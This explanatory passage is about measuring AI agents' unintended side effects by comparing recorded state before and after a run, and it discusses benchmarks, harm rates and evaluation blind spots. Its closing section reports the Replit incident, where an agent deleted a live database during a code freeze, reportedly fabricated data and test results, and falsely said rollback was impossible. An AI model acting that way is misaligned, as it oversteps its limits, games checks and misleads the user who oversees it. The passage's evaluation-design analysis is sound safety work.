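An evaluator who can't predict an agent's effects can still measure them afterwards. The simplest method is to record the whole state before the agent starts and after it finishes, then compare the two. Every change that nobody asked for counts as a side effect, as in the planners' definition. The method doesn't need a list of each action's effects, so it can reveal effects that nobody expected.

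AppWorld, a benchmark by Trivedi and colleagues (2024), uses this approach for agents that work with nine simulated apps. *Small agents should know what their tools do* explains that AppWorld's tests on the final database also detect unintended changes. EffectWorld makes similar checks but derives some of them from the tools' declarations, so nobody has to write every check separately for each task.

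SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, is more selective. The tests that fail before the agent's repair and must pass afterwards represent the goal. Other tests already pass and must pass again at the end, so they work like restore constraints.

A designer could write four tests for the disk. The fourth opens the paper from its usual location, as the user's fixed routine did in the discussion of policy side effects.

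| Test | Before | After plan A | After plan B | After plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disk has free space | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| A copy of the paper exists | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| A copy of the video exists | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| The paper opens from its usual location | passes | fails | passes | fails |

Without the last test, plan C would be acceptable. Tests can therefore accept a backup as a substitute, which a simple count of changed facts can't. But somebody has to think of each test, as with each dont-disturb constraint.

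*The Helpful Agent Problem* uses the absent team's tests in the same role and hides them from the agents. A favour counts as harmful if those tests fail and undoing the favour makes them pass again. The second condition keeps the evaluator from blaming an agent for somebody else's mistake. But if two changes each broke the service, undoing either one alone wouldn't repair it, so neither would count as harmful.

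Recent models differ widely on these tests. In the main experiment, when the warm-up tasks contained no traps, 75.2% of the favours Gemini-3.7-Flash did on trap tasks caused harm, compared with 70.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 49.7% for GPT-6-Luna. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did no harm in this condition, but it did fewer favours than the others. Li and colleagues (2026) found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs on ClawsBench, a benchmark for agents that use simulated email, calendars and documents, even when the agents had its full set of supporting instructions and tools.

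### Damage that the comparison misses

A comparison covers only what somebody has recorded. If an agent emails a confidential paper to the wrong person, a record of the mailbox shows one extra sent message but not what the recipient does with the paper. *Small agents should know what their tools do* therefore classifies sending an email as destructive, even though it deletes nothing.

Temporary damage can also disappear before the final check. Suppose the disk agent makes the user's private files public for ten minutes and then makes them private again. The states before and after are identical, but a stranger may have copied the files in between. To detect the exposure, the evaluator would have to check the state after every action, as dont-disturb requires.

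Other damage appears only later. If an agent schedules a backup to be deleted at midnight, an evaluator who compares states at noon will still find every copy, and will see the scheduled deletion only if scheduled jobs were recorded. SafeLife lets the simulation run on to reveal delayed effects, which is easy in a game but much harder on a company's computers.

Rare damage may not occur during testing. If an agent destroys a file in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it will destroy none in 20 test runs, and about a 5% chance that it will destroy none in 300.

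A clean result is also worthless if the agent can change the tests or make up their results, so the evaluator has to run the tests separately and keep the record of the starting state where the agent can't alter it.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent shouldn't change anything, but it deleted the live database. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent reportedly also produced fake data and fabricated test results.

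The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025).

An ordinary search for threats would probably not have prevented the deletion, because a planner protects the database only if a later step in its plan needs it. A dont-disturb constraint on the live records could have blocked the command, but only if the planner knew the command would affect the live database and not a test copy. A rule to ask for confirmation before every destructive action wouldn't have required the agent to know which database it was using. Lemkin had already given the agent a similar instruction in words, though, so a separate program would have had to enforce the rule.

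Comparing the database before and after would have revealed the missing records regardless of what the agent reported. On the live system, this check would have detected the loss only after it happened. If the agent had first run its commands on a copy, the same check could have caught the loss before it reached the real data.

A measure of lost options might have underestimated the problem, because the data turned out to be recoverable. But Lemkin didn't know that at first, and the agent's false statement could have led him to give up on recovering it. The incident therefore had an epistemic side effect, which neither a threat test nor a comparison of database records would detect.

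Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced better rollback and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Replit also began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so a mistaken command in development can't delete live data, even if neither the agent nor its user has predicted what the command will do.
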